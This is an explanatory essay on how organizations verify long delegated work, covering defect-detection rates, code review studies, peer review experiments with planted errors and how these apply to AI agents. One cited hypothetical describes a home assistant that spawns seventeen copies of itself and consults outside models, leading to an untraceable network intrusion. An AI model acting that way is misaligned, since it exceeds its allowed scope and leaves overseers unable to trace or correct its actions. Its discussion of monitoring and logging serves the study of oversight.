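# How organizations verify weeks-long human work, and what transfers to AI agents

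## What it takes to verify weeks of delegated work

Verification means finding out whether delivered work meets its requirements before relying on it. Organizations routinely do this with work that took weeks and that nobody watched in full, such as code changes, scientific papers, company accounts and buildings. They use reviews, inspections, audits, warranties and reputations, and researchers have measured how much several of these methods catch. The same problem now comes up with AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little or no human input.

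Suppose a company hires a contractor to move its customer records and billing from an old software system to a new one. The contractor works mostly alone for six weeks, then hands over several thousand lines of migration scripts and a running system, and says that everything works. The manager who commissioned the job has two days to accept the work, which releases the final payment, or reject it. In that time the manager can log in, put some invoices through the new system, compare a few balances with the old one and ask questions, but cannot check everything the contractor did.

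The manager, or principal, is the person or organization that commissions work and must decide whether to accept it. The contractor is the hired party, which economists call the "agent", a confusing term when the worker is software.

The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *The Economics of Agency* (1984), split the principal's difficulty into hidden action and hidden information. Hidden action means that the principal cannot observe what the hired party does, and that the result depends only partly on it. The principal therefore cannot work out the hired party's effort from the result. If the billing run crashes a month after handover, the cause may be a test that the contractor skipped, or a corrupt record from fifteen years ago that no reasonable care would have caught. A smooth first month doesn't prove that the contractor was careful, either.

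Hidden information means that the hired party acts on something it has learned and the principal has not. For example, a contractor might find in week three that 4,000 customers appear twice in the data and write a rule for merging them. The manager can read the rule but can't tell whether it is right, because that depends on what the contractor saw in the data, which the manager never looked at.

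Hidden action gives rise to moral hazard, the hired party's temptation to cut effort or cheat when the principal cannot see what it does. The term comes from insurance. Arrow notes that a fire policy makes the owner less careful and can even make arson profitable. According to the Nobel Prize's *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (2016), a plain-language account of contract theory, moral hazard requires both a conflict of interest and imperfect measurement. A contractor who wanted exactly what the manager wants would need no watching, and a manager who could see every action could pay for the right ones. Honest contractors also make mistakes, and at delivery the manager usually cannot tell a mistake from a shortcut.

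### Defects and detection rates

A defect is any point where the work fails a requirement. A check's detection rate is the share of the defects present that it finds. A false alarm is a report of a defect that does not exist, and an escaped defect is one that remains in the work after all the checks.

Detection rates are hard to measure because nobody knows how many defects the work originally contained. *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (Capers Jones, 2011) describes a common workaround, which is to add the defects developers found before release to those customers report in the next 90 days, and treat the sum as the total. If the developers found 90 and customers report 10, the rate is 90%. This method overstates the detection rate when some defects go unnoticed during those 90 days. The International Software Benchmark Standards Group stops counting after 30 days, and its rates are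 higher. Planted-error studies avoid having to estimate the total, because experimenters insert known errors into the work and count how many the checkers find.

*A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) collected results in which software tests found between 7% and 89% of the defects, with a mean of 50%. Inspections, in which people read the work, found 34% on average, with an even wider range. These means are rules of thumb at best, because the survey gave a single experiment the same weight as an average over many.

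An overall detection rate can also hide a much lower rate for the most severe defects. In the projects Wagner reports on, three bug-finding tools for Java found 81% of the known defects but only 22% of the most severe ones. On average, 66% of the tools' warnings were false alarms. A manager with two days to check the work would have to spend some of that time separating the real warnings from the false ones.

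Most organizations check more than once. If delivered work contains D defects and passes through two checks with detection rates r1 and r2, then

escaped defects = D × (1 − r1) × (1 − r2)

If a piece of work has 100 defects and each check finds 40% of the defects that reach it, the first check finds 40 and leaves 60. The second finds 24 of the remaining 60 and leaves 36. Together the two checks catch 64% of the defects, well below the 80% you would get by adding their rates. A third check of the same quality would still leave about 22.

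The formula assumes that the checks miss defects independently, so a defect the first check missed is no harder for the second to find than any other. This assumption is often too optimistic. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) proved that repeating the same check does worse than the formula predicts whenever some defects are harder for it to find than others, while two different checks can do better or worse than predicted.

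Jones works through a longer chain, in which an application with 5,000 defects goes through four rounds of testing with detection rates of 38%, 40%, 35% and 42%. By the formula, 701 defects escape. Jones also assumes that every hundred repairs introduce seven new defects, which should raise the total to about 835. The published answer is 613, because the table subtracts the new defects at several steps where it should add them. By any of these figures, four rounds of mediocre testing leave hundreds of defects in the product.

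According to Jones, acceptance testing, the check our manager is about to do, finds 15% to 40% of defects, with an average of 35%. These figures are so round that they look more like estimates than counts. Still, if they are roughly right, a manager who receives a migration with 100 defects and relies on acceptance testing alone will put about 65 of them into service.

### Three families of devices

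Nearly every way to verify delegated work involves inspecting the product, inspecting how the hired party made it, or making the hired party bear the consequences if it turns out bad.

Checking the product includes reading the code or report, running tests, and sampling transactions from a set of accounts. Checking how it was made includes visits during the work and hold points, where work must stop until an inspector approves it. It also includes examining process records, which are made as the work is done, such as laboratory notebooks or a program's dated change history. Consequences include withheld payment, warranties, liability for damage and the loss of future contracts. Independence concerns who does the checking, so an independent checker can examine either the product or the process.

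The first two families match the distinction in organizational research between control by outcomes and control by behavior. Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, argues that it is better to monitor behavior when the principal can specify the right steps in advance, and outcomes when they are easy to measure. In a field study of 54 retail stores, Eisenhardt found that how the stores paid salespeople was strongly related to how fully the steps of their work could be specified in advance.

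Nobody could have listed the right steps for the six-week migration beforehand, and its worst faults may not surface until the accountants close the year. For such tasks, the organizational literature also recommends selecting and training people who share the organization's goals. Eisenhardt has no separate family for consequences, because in economic theory rewards attach to whatever the principal measures. Verification needs a separate family for them because they change how good the measurement has to be.

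A larger penalty can make up for a weaker check, provided the contractor can pay it and expects the company to collect. For example, properly comparing every old balance with every new one might take $4,000 worth of the contractor's time, and the manager's two-day check might have only a one-in-five chance of revealing that the contractor skipped the comparison. If the contract lets the company withhold $30,000 when it finds out, skipping saves $4,000 but loses $6,000 on average, so a contractor who does the calculation will make the comparison. If the company can withhold only $10,000, the expected loss is $2,000 and skipping is more profitable. A one-year warranty extends the penalty beyond the two-day check by putting the contractor's money at risk for every fault that shows up in use.

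In the formula, checks reduce the fraction of defects that escape, while consequences reduce D, the number delivered. If the prospect of losing the final payment leads the contractor to deliver 30 defects instead of 100, the same two 40% checks leave about 11 instead of 36, so a weak inspection can be enough. But consequences prevent only the defects that more care or honesty would have avoided, and they can distort the work. The Nobel Prize account gives the example of teachers whose salaries depend on test scores, who may neglect skills the tests don't measure. A contractor whose payment depends on the acceptance tests has the same incentive to concentrate on what those tests cover.

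### When the hired party is an AI agent

Researchers use a task horizon to describe the length of work that AI agents can manage. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the task duration, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which an agent reaches a stated probability of success. It is estimated from repeated attempts at software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. Early in the year, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, cited the evaluation group METR's figure of nearly five hours for software engineering. That figure is already out of date, since as of December 2026 the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

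An agent working at its 50% horizon fails half the time. The horizon is measured by how long a task would take a human, so the agent may finish much sooner. It could deliver a six-week migration within days, and the manager's two days of checking would then be a large part of the schedule. Extending the measurement to jobs of that size is also laborious, because it requires tasks that long, a sound estimate of the human time for each, and repeated attempts by the agent.

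AI agents differ from human contractors in several ways that affect verification. One is that they own nothing, and Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that financial penalties or social sanctions can be applied to them in the usual way. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out that a principal who wants to steer an agent by reward and punishment must either understand what motivates it or assume that it responds to incentives as people do. The people and firms that build or deploy the agent do have money to lose, so the third family of devices may have to act on them instead. Arbel and colleagues propose creating a legal entity, owned by humans and run by AI agents, that could hold property and therefore lose it.

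A company can also test one configuration of an AI agent and then run a thousand identical copies of it, which it can't do with a reliable contractor. The copies share the same flaws, so one copy is a poor checker of another. Copying can also make it hard to establish which agent did the work. Arbel and colleagues imagine a home assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models to speed up an internet connection. When investigators arrive three months later about an intrusion into a defense contractor's network, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can say which one approved the connection.

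Complete logs would help there. An agent acts by sending commands to software tools, so whoever runs it can record every command and every response. A manager would have to film a human contractor for six weeks to get a comparable record. The log reveals most hidden action and some hidden information, such as the duplicate customer records the agent examined before it wrote its merging rule. Someone still has to read the log and judge the rule. Kolt warns that monitoring may fail when agents work at great speed and scale, or take actions that people find hard to interpret. Logs can also be incomplete, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that test reports state how complete the record of each run is.

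The last property, that a principal can run the same job again for a small fraction of what a second contractor would charge, has hardly any counterpart in human contracting. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated runs to measure consistency. An agent attempts one task several times, and its consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score measures predictability and has to be read alongside the success rate. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the paper found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

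Later tests support the same conclusion. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), from October, 24 tasks had at least one successful run, but only 12 of those succeeded on every run. A principal who sees one success therefore cannot tell whether the task would succeed every time. The share of tasks whose results varied between runs ranged from 18% for the steadiest model to 46% for the least steady. A second campaign with the least steady model, on a larger set of tasks, gave 25%, so the measure is itself noisy.

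The manager can now check the work by re-running it, which was never affordable before. Five agents can each run the migration on a copy of the data, and the manager can spend the two days on the customer balances where their results differ. Balances on which all five agree may still be wrong, because the agents can make the same mistake.

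## Reading the finished product: what software code review catches

Besides re-running the migration, the manager can ask another engineer to read the scripts. A reader can find faults that comparing balances would miss, such as a merging rule that works on today's records but will fail on next month's. Software developers call this code review, and researchers have been measuring it since the 1970s.

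### From formal inspection to the pull request

Michael Fagan of IBM described the formal version in *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976). Four people take part: a moderator who runs the inspection, the designer of the program, the programmer who wrote the code, and a tester. If the others don't know the program, the designer starts with an overview. Each participant then studies the code alone. At the meeting, one of them paraphrases it aloud, following every branch at least once, while the others point out errors. The team records the errors, the programmer fixes them after the meeting, and the moderator checks the fixes. If more than 5% of the code has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

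The meeting covers about 150 lines an hour and stops after two hours, before people get too tired to spot errors. At that pace, 3,000 lines of migration scripts would take ten meetings, but our manager has only two days. Fagan reported high detection rates, including 82% of all the errors that came to light in a program at the insurer Aetna.

According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), today's code review developed as a lighter alternative. The author submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and either the author or a software tool picks one or more reviewers, who read the changed lines and comment on them. The author answers or revises, and the exchange continues until the reviewers accept or reject the change. An accepted change is merged into the shared code. Nobody reads the code aloud or sets a pace,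 and an approval doesn't show whether the reviewer spent a minute or an hour on the change.

Reviewers also work best on small pieces. If a contractor submitted a pull request every day or two, the migration would go through perhaps twenty reviews before handover, each covering a few hundred lines. A manager who first sees the code at the end gets it all at once and doesn't have time for Fagan's slow meetings.

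### How many defects readers find

In Wagner's survey of the literature, inspections found 34% of defects on average, with a median of 30% and a range from 8.5% to 92.7%. If the migration contains 100 defects, an inspection might therefore miss as few as 7 of them or more than 90.

The Space Shuttle's onboard software received a level of care that few commercial projects can justify. Its developers maintained one program for many years, formally inspected changes and, when an error got through, looked for the step that should have caught it.

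Detection rates vary partly because studies measure them differently. Counts based on customers' reports tend to overstate the rate, unlike studies that plant errors, and some results describe one reader while others describe a whole team. But readers also differ in skill, in the material they get, and in how much time they have.

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections in Large Scale Software Development* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) tested whether it matters how an inspection is organized. Over 18 months, the researchers ran a randomized experiment on a live project at Lucent Technologies, with 88 inspections of code the company needed anyway. They drew reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers, and varied the size of the team (one, two or four reviewers) and the number of teams that inspected the same code (one or two). When there were two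 teams, they also varied whether the code's author had to fix the defects the first team found before the second team started. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the researchers compared the number found per thousand lines.

None of these choices made a significant difference to the defects found, even though the formula for independent checks predicts a clear gain from a second team. Some combinations did make the inspection take far longer. The experiment spread 88 inspections over several combinations, so it may have been too small to show a modest gain. The teams may also have found and missed largely the same defects. In a follow-up, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (1998), Porter, Siy and colleagues found that the particular code, author and reviewers explained much more of the variation than the structure of the inspection did. On this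 evidence, a manager should care more about finding a reviewer who knows billing systems than about how many people read the scripts.

### What reviewers comment on and what they miss

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird studied the lighter kind of review at Microsoft. They observed and interviewed developers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the most common reason for reviewing, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects, and most of those pointed out fairly simple logic errors. About twice as many suggested improvements to code that already worked, such as making it easier to read.

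The 14% is a share of comments, not a detection rate. A reviewer could find every defect in a change and still write mostly about other things. But it suggests that reviewers spend much of their effort on things other than defects, and the interviews point to a possible reason. Developers told Bacchelli and Bird that the hardest part of reviewing is understanding what a change is for and how it affects code that isn't on the screen. A reviewer who doesn't understand the change can still notice a misspelled name or a missing check for an empty value, but can't spot the error in the merging rule without knowing why 4,000 customers appear twice.

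Reviewers' attention also runs out. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, lists the files in a pull request alphabetically, and *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a file's place in that list affects how well people review it. In 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, files near the top received more comments than files further down, even after allowing for differences such as the number of lines added. Because the early files might still have deserved more comments, the researchers also ran an experiment in which 106 participants reviewed a change with two defects planted in different files. Half saw one defective file first and the other last, and the other half saw the two files in swapped positions.

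Position made no difference for one of the defects, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last. If half the reviewers find such a defect when its file comes first (odds of one to one), about 26% find it when the file comes last. Two defects are too few to tell which kinds are harder to find in a late file, but a manager with two reviewers could easily give them the files in opposite orders.

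Security defects are among the most damaging to miss. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), Paul, Turzo and Bosu compared 516 reviews that had caught a security defect with 374 that had let one through, all from Chromium OS, Google's operating system for laptops. The project requires a review of every change, so someone had approved each of those 374 changes. The comparison shows how the two groups differed, but it doesn't establish a detection rate of 58%, because the researchers collected the groups separately and nobody knows how many security defects remain undiscovered.

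Reviewers were more likely to catch the defect when the review took longer and when they and the author had often reviewed each other's work. They were less likely to catch it when the change touched many directories, when the file had been changed many times before and, surprisingly, when they had done a great many reviews. Perhaps the busiest reviewers had the least time for each one. Detection also varied by type of defect, so some kinds of security flaw are harder to see by reading the code. The study is observational, so none of these factors is necessarily a cause, but most of them are consistent with the findings from Microsoft, where the difficulty lay in understanding the change.

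### What else review is for

Code review misses two thirds of defects and takes up hours of an engineer's week, so finding defects would not be enough to justify it. Bacchelli and Bird found that it also spreads knowledge of the code, keeps team members aware of each other's work and produces alternative solutions. Newman and colleagues add shared ownership of the code. One of their interviewees called review the main way to follow what happens in the product, and so hesitated to let an AI reviewer run unattended.

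Counts of the defects reviewers find leave out other benefits of review. Suppose an engineer at the company reads the contractor's migration scripts and finds nothing wrong. If the billing run crashes a month later, after the contractor has moved on, that engineer already knows the scripts and can start on the repair at once. The review may also have prevented defects, since a contractor who expects a colleague to read the scripts has a reason to tidy them up first.

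Some of these benefits depend on having a human author. A reviewer who explains a mistake to a junior developer improves the developer's next change as well as this one. An AI agent usually starts its next task with no memory of the comment, unless somebody has added the lesson to its instructions.

### When AI agents write the code

AI tools have greatly increased the amount of code waiting for review. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimate that the tools raised the number of commits, the small saved changes that make up a pull request, by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. An October 2026 article in Pipeline Mag, *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back*, gives the same researchers' figures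 for autonomous agents as 240% for commits, 80% for projects and 30% for releases.

Demirer and colleagues put the loss down to human steps in production that have not sped up to match. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one input can stand in for the other, and at zero, extra AI effort would be useless without extra human effort. In a standard production formula with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

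output = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where A is AI effort and H is human effort, both starting at 1. If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, and H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption made here for illustration, but any weights would produce a ceiling of this kind.

Review is only one of the human steps, alongside deciding what to build and preparing a release. The Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied review directly, following 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and comparing those that had adopted coding agents with those that had not yet. An AI-generated article in Pipeline Mag summarizes their results. After adoption, firms produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. The number of tasks they completed did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase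 of more than 12%. The average review took 49% longer, reviewers wrote 35% more comments per pull request, and the share of pull requests sent back for changes rose from 13% to about 25%.

On these averages, a firm that handled 100 pull requests in a given period before adoption would have sent back 13 and passed 87 without asking for changes. After adoption, it would handle 123 in the same period, send back about 31 and pass about 92. Reviewers therefore returned more than twice as many pull requests as before, while the number that passed at the first attempt grew by only 6%.

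Why reviewers send more back is less clear. The pull requests had not become larger, so Pipeline Mag infers that the agents' drafts need more repair. But a junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that, after AI-generated code caused outages, a new rule required a senior colleague to approve it. Stricter rules would raise the share sent back even if the drafts were as good as before. Jellyfish, which supplied the data, wrote of an earlier version covering 500 firms that code quality did not seem to be suffering. Jellyfish sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it has a stake in the findings. The data also end in March 2026, before the current generation of agents.

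### Slower review and worse review

The firms' reviews became slower, but not necessarily worse. A reviewer who takes 50% longer and returns twice as many changes may be catching more defects than before, and in Chromium OS longer reviews were more successful. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went 11.8% more rounds when the code was AI-written. Delay is a problem for a company that wants to ship software, but verification is worse only if reviewers now miss a larger share of the defects.

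Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Among those who had worked before AI tools arrived, 47% said it was now more common for them to review less thoroughly than they would like, and 19% said it was less common. Overly large pull requests had become more common according to 60% and less common according to 13%. For subtly incorrect code, the figures were 40% and 26%. One interviewee said of hurried authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another recalled an AI-written fix that solved its problem but broke the way almost everyone views their mail, which the team noticed only after merging it.

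These are opinions from a single company, and 9% of the developers who received the survey answered it. Their reports that pull requests have grown larger also conflict with Chen and Stratton, who measured pull request size and found no significant change. Developers may well have reported growth because they remember the few very large ones.

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) measured developers' behavior in open-source projects instead of asking about it. The study followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after they began to work with agents, along with 228 developers in projects without agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. This resembles the decline that the surveyed developers describe, but agents probably didn't cause it, since it also occurred in the comparison group.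 The comparison projects may not have been free of AI, however, because a developer can paste in code from a chatbot without leaving a trace of an agent. The agent users did differ from the comparison group in welcome ways, as their pull request descriptions grew by 77% and their testing improved somewhat.

A review can't catch anything if it never happens. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted the reviews of 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to fairly popular projects on GitHub. Some 61% had no recorded review at all, and only 16% showed any sign of a human reviewer. Taken alone, these figures suggest that people wave AI-written code through. The picture changes when the comparison is limited to projects for which the dataset contains both human and AI authors:

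| Recorded review | AI authors, all projects | AI authors, shared projects | Human authors, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| With a human taking part | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Within the same projects, people took part in reviewing AI-written and human-written changes almost equally often. The high overall figure comes from the remaining projects, where 74% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review and a human took part in only 10%. So the agents' work often went unreviewed mainly because of where they submitted it. This is mildly encouraging for a principal, since an organization that routinely reviews changes tends to keep doing so when the author is an AI agent.

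But people do different things in those reviews. Duma and colleagues classified 26% of the human comments on agents' changes as instructions to an AI tool, for instance to fix a failed test, compared with 2% of those on human authors' changes. They count a bare "looks good to me" as human review, but not an approval without comment, even if the reviewer read the change. Their totals also include pull requests that were never merged, so they can't show how much unread code went into use. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that agents' changes still receive less review than human ones, though the gap is narrowing, and that projects merge agents' changes faster.

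AI reviewers fill part of the gap. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a November survey, sponsored by a seller of AI review tools, in which 47% of respondents said their organization relies on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. AI review largely replaced human review there. An AI reviewer's usefulness depends on whether it misses the same defects as the code's author.

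None of these studies planted errors in AI-written code and counted how many reviewers found, so they can't show whether the detection rate has fallen. Bug counts are a poor substitute. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from the analytics company Faros AI in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and had 9% more bugs. If both figures are totals, those teams had 45% fewer bugs per merged pull request. The code might have improved, or many of its bugs might not have surfaced yet.

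Even if reviewers find the same share of defects, more code means more escaped defects. If reviewers find 34% of defects and a firm writes 30% more code of the same quality, 30% more defects get past them. To keep the number of escaped defects from rising, reviewers would have to find 49% of defects.

### What a reviewer needs from the author

Reviewing code written by people works best when the reviewer understands the change, has time to read it and can ask the author about it. Asking is less useful when an AI agent wrote the code. At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, a human developer usually submits the agent's code, and 49% of respondents said that these developers now fail to explain or justify a change more often, while 26% said less often. One interviewee asked why the code did something and was told that the AI had done it and the developer had left it like that. Reviewers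 can ask the agent instead, but a fluent answer doesn't prove that the code does what the agent says.

Reviewers also used to decide how closely to read a change based on what they knew of its author. One interviewee said that colleagues who usually wrote working code used to get a lighter review, but that every change now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's, because nobody can tell how much of it the colleague has looked at. This removes a shortcut that had let reviewers spend their time on the riskiest changes.

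A principal who commissions work from an agent can fix some of this by having the agent split a 3,000-line change into twenty small ones, describe the purpose of each, and rewrite any that the reviewer finds hard to follow. This costs little, whereas a human contractor would charge for the extra work and might resent it. In the survey, developers rated such ways of shifting work from the reviewer to the author among the most helpful.

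The effects of using AI to help review code are less clear. Among surveyed developers who used it, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. Yet they reported slightly more trouble keeping up with the volume than developers who did not use it, possibly because those with the longest queues were the most likely to try it.

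## Judging a written report: what scientific peer review catches

A contractor who hands over a migration usually includes a report that describes the steps taken, lists the tests and states that all the balances match. The manager can read the report in an afternoon, while reading the scripts would take far longer. Scientific journals routinely judge work by written reports. In peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to a few researchers in the same field, who read it and advise on whether to publish it.

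Unlike a code reviewer, who can see the work itself, a peer reviewer usually has only the authors' account of it, and cannot tell whether the patients existed or the instruments gave the reported readings. Drawing on 13 years as editor of the BMJ, a general medical journal, Richard Smith concluded in *Peer review* (2006) that the process works on trust. Smith later wrote in Times Higher Education that if a study reports 200 patients, for example, reviewers and editors assume there were 200. The BMJ reserved the right to ask authors for their raw data, but used that right only once or twice, because going through the data proved difficult, expensive and slow.

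Peer review is therefore a poor defense against fabricated research. It is more likely to catch faults that are visible in the written report, such as a badly designed trial, a wrong calculation or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the results.

### Planting errors in manuscripts

Medical journals have tested their reviewers since the 1990s by planting errors in papers. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper the BMJ had already accepted and sent it to the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied, about half of those asked, commented on two weaknesses on average, and nobody found more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed the number found.

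In the same year, William Baxt and colleagues sent the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal a fictitious manuscript full of deliberate errors. The reviewers missed two thirds of the major ones. According to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% did not realize that the results failed to support the conclusions.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a later experiment at the BMJ, in which 607 reviewers received three papers in turn, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. On average, they found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. The reviewers knew they were in a study, so they had some reason to be careful.

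Between the first and second papers, one group of reviewers attended a one-day workshop, another worked through a training package at home, and the rest received no training. According to an earlier report on this trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), trained reviewers found about three major errors in the second paper and untrained ones about two. Six months later, the researchers could no longer see any benefit. Training also didn't change the time reviewers spent, which was a little under two hours per paper according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

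Planted errors may be harder or easier to spot than real ones. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* by using a published article on stem cell treatment for heart failure that already contained 39 discrepancies, or pairs of statements that cannot both be true. One table gave 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, which would be 36.2 people. Another showed a measurement falling from 1,546 to 1,539 but listed the change as −29.3.

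The researchers asked 260 readers to check the tables and figures for discrepancies. On average the readers found 4.7% of them, and 62% found none. Half the readers were medical students, and the median time spent was only 20 minutes, but even readers who had published research and spent at least that long found just 11.5%. Checking arithmetic is dull, and people who know a subject well tend to read for the argument. Many readers said afterwards that they had been thinking about what the results meant, and only 30% described searching both of the main tables for contradictions.

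### Stopping at the first fatal flaw

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was unknowingly one of the reviewers in the BMJ's eight-error experiment. In a letter to Times Higher Education, Greenhalgh recalled telling the journal that the paper had fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable. Greenhalgh listed three of the flaws and offered a fuller list, but the editors never asked for it. Greenhalgh suspects that many other reviewers did the same, since a reviewer who has found enough flaws to reject a paper has no reason to keep listing them. If so, the experiments measure how many errors reviewers report, and reviewers may be able to find many more.

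Early stopping probably doesn't account for most of the missed errors. If it did, reviewers who recommended rejection should have listed fewer errors than those willing to see the paper published, because only the first group could stop early. Schroter and colleagues found that the reviewers who rejected the paper listed more errors overall. More than 60% of them spotted biased randomization, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject. It was the error reviewers noticed most often. In Baxt's study, reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, those who wanted revisions found 30%, and those who would have accepted the paper found 17%.

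Reviewers who rejected the paper may have reported fewer flaws because they stopped looking early, but that can't explain why the others, who missed most of its flaws, didn't reject it.

Greenhalgh still has a point about what the numbers mean for the decision. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of finding any given major error, independently of the rest. About 4% of reviewers would then find no major errors in a paper with nine (0.7^9), compared with 70% for a paper with one. The experiments used manuscripts so bad that even a mediocre reader could reject them, but a competent contractor's report is more likely to contain one serious error than nine. The manager also needs the full list of errors, because the usual response to a faulty migration is to have it repaired, and asking an AI reviewer for the rest of the list adds almost no expense.

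### AI reviewers take the same test

Researchers now run these experiments on AI models. In an early one, described in *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), they planted one error in each of 13 computer science papers, and the models found 7 of the errors. The best current systems do considerably better.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, since different systems missed different errors. The seven that no system caught were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

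Litvak did not measure false alarms, so it's hard to say how useful the 71 catches would be in practice. A reviewer that objects to every second sentence will flag many planted errors by chance. Pooling the systems combines their false alarms as well as their catches.

For *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and kept a clean copy of each paper for comparison. The errors ranged from a wrong sign in a minor term of an equation to percentages that add up to more than 100. The best of twelve AI reviewers found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. On the clean copies, most systems' comments were clearly false less than 10% of the time. Comments about mathematics were much less reliable: 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

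The instructions mattered almost as much as the choice of model. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of detailed instructions on what to check. The table shows the share of planted errors each model found.

| Model | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, long instructions | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, long instructions |
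|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

Longer instructions aren't always better. With a condensed version, GPT-5.5 found 69% of the errors in astrophysics, which was more than with the full version, and 76% in machine learning, which was somewhat fewer. Still, the weaker models gained a great deal from the instructions, and this kind of training doesn't wear off after six months, because the model receives the instructions again with every paper.

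These results have weaknesses. AI models planted the errors and also judged whether a review had caught them, and a human checked those judgments for only one paper. Zubeldia and colleagues also built Skepthical, one of the twelve systems, which came first in astrophysics.

Weaker models can do very badly. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older models that anyone can download on 145 errors, each of which contradicted something else in the same paper. The models found 12% of the errors, and 22% after Alharbi added a sentence telling them to cross-check claims. They gave even clearly rejected papers about 7 out of 10, compared with an average of 3.4 from human reviewers. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures the model had not received. Weaker and stronger models both write fluent reports, so a principal who buys "AI review"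 without testing it could end up with either.

### Omissions and checklists

The seven errors that no system caught in Litvak's test suggest that omissions are generally hard to detect. A reader can sometimes spot a wrong number because it conflicts with another number in the report, but noticing a missing paragraph requires an independent idea of what the report should contain. Litvak's abstract doesn't give the number of omissions among the 100 errors, so the seven don't yield a detection rate for omissions. The other two AI experiments provide little evidence on this problem, since Alharbi used only errors that other evidence in the paper contradicted, and Zubeldia and colleagues left out questions such as whether a study lacked a necessary control group.

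Human reviewers also miss many flaws in written reports. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomized trials, such as not explaining how the researchers assigned patients to treatments.

A checklist can help reviewers who don't know what a report should contain. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019) describes a test of COBPeer, an online tool based on the standard list of what a report of a randomized trial must contain. The researchers recruited 119 beginners who had never reviewed a trial, gave them a short online course and had each assess one manuscript. Using the tool, the beginners checked eight items from the list and whether the authors had switched the main outcome after registering the trial.

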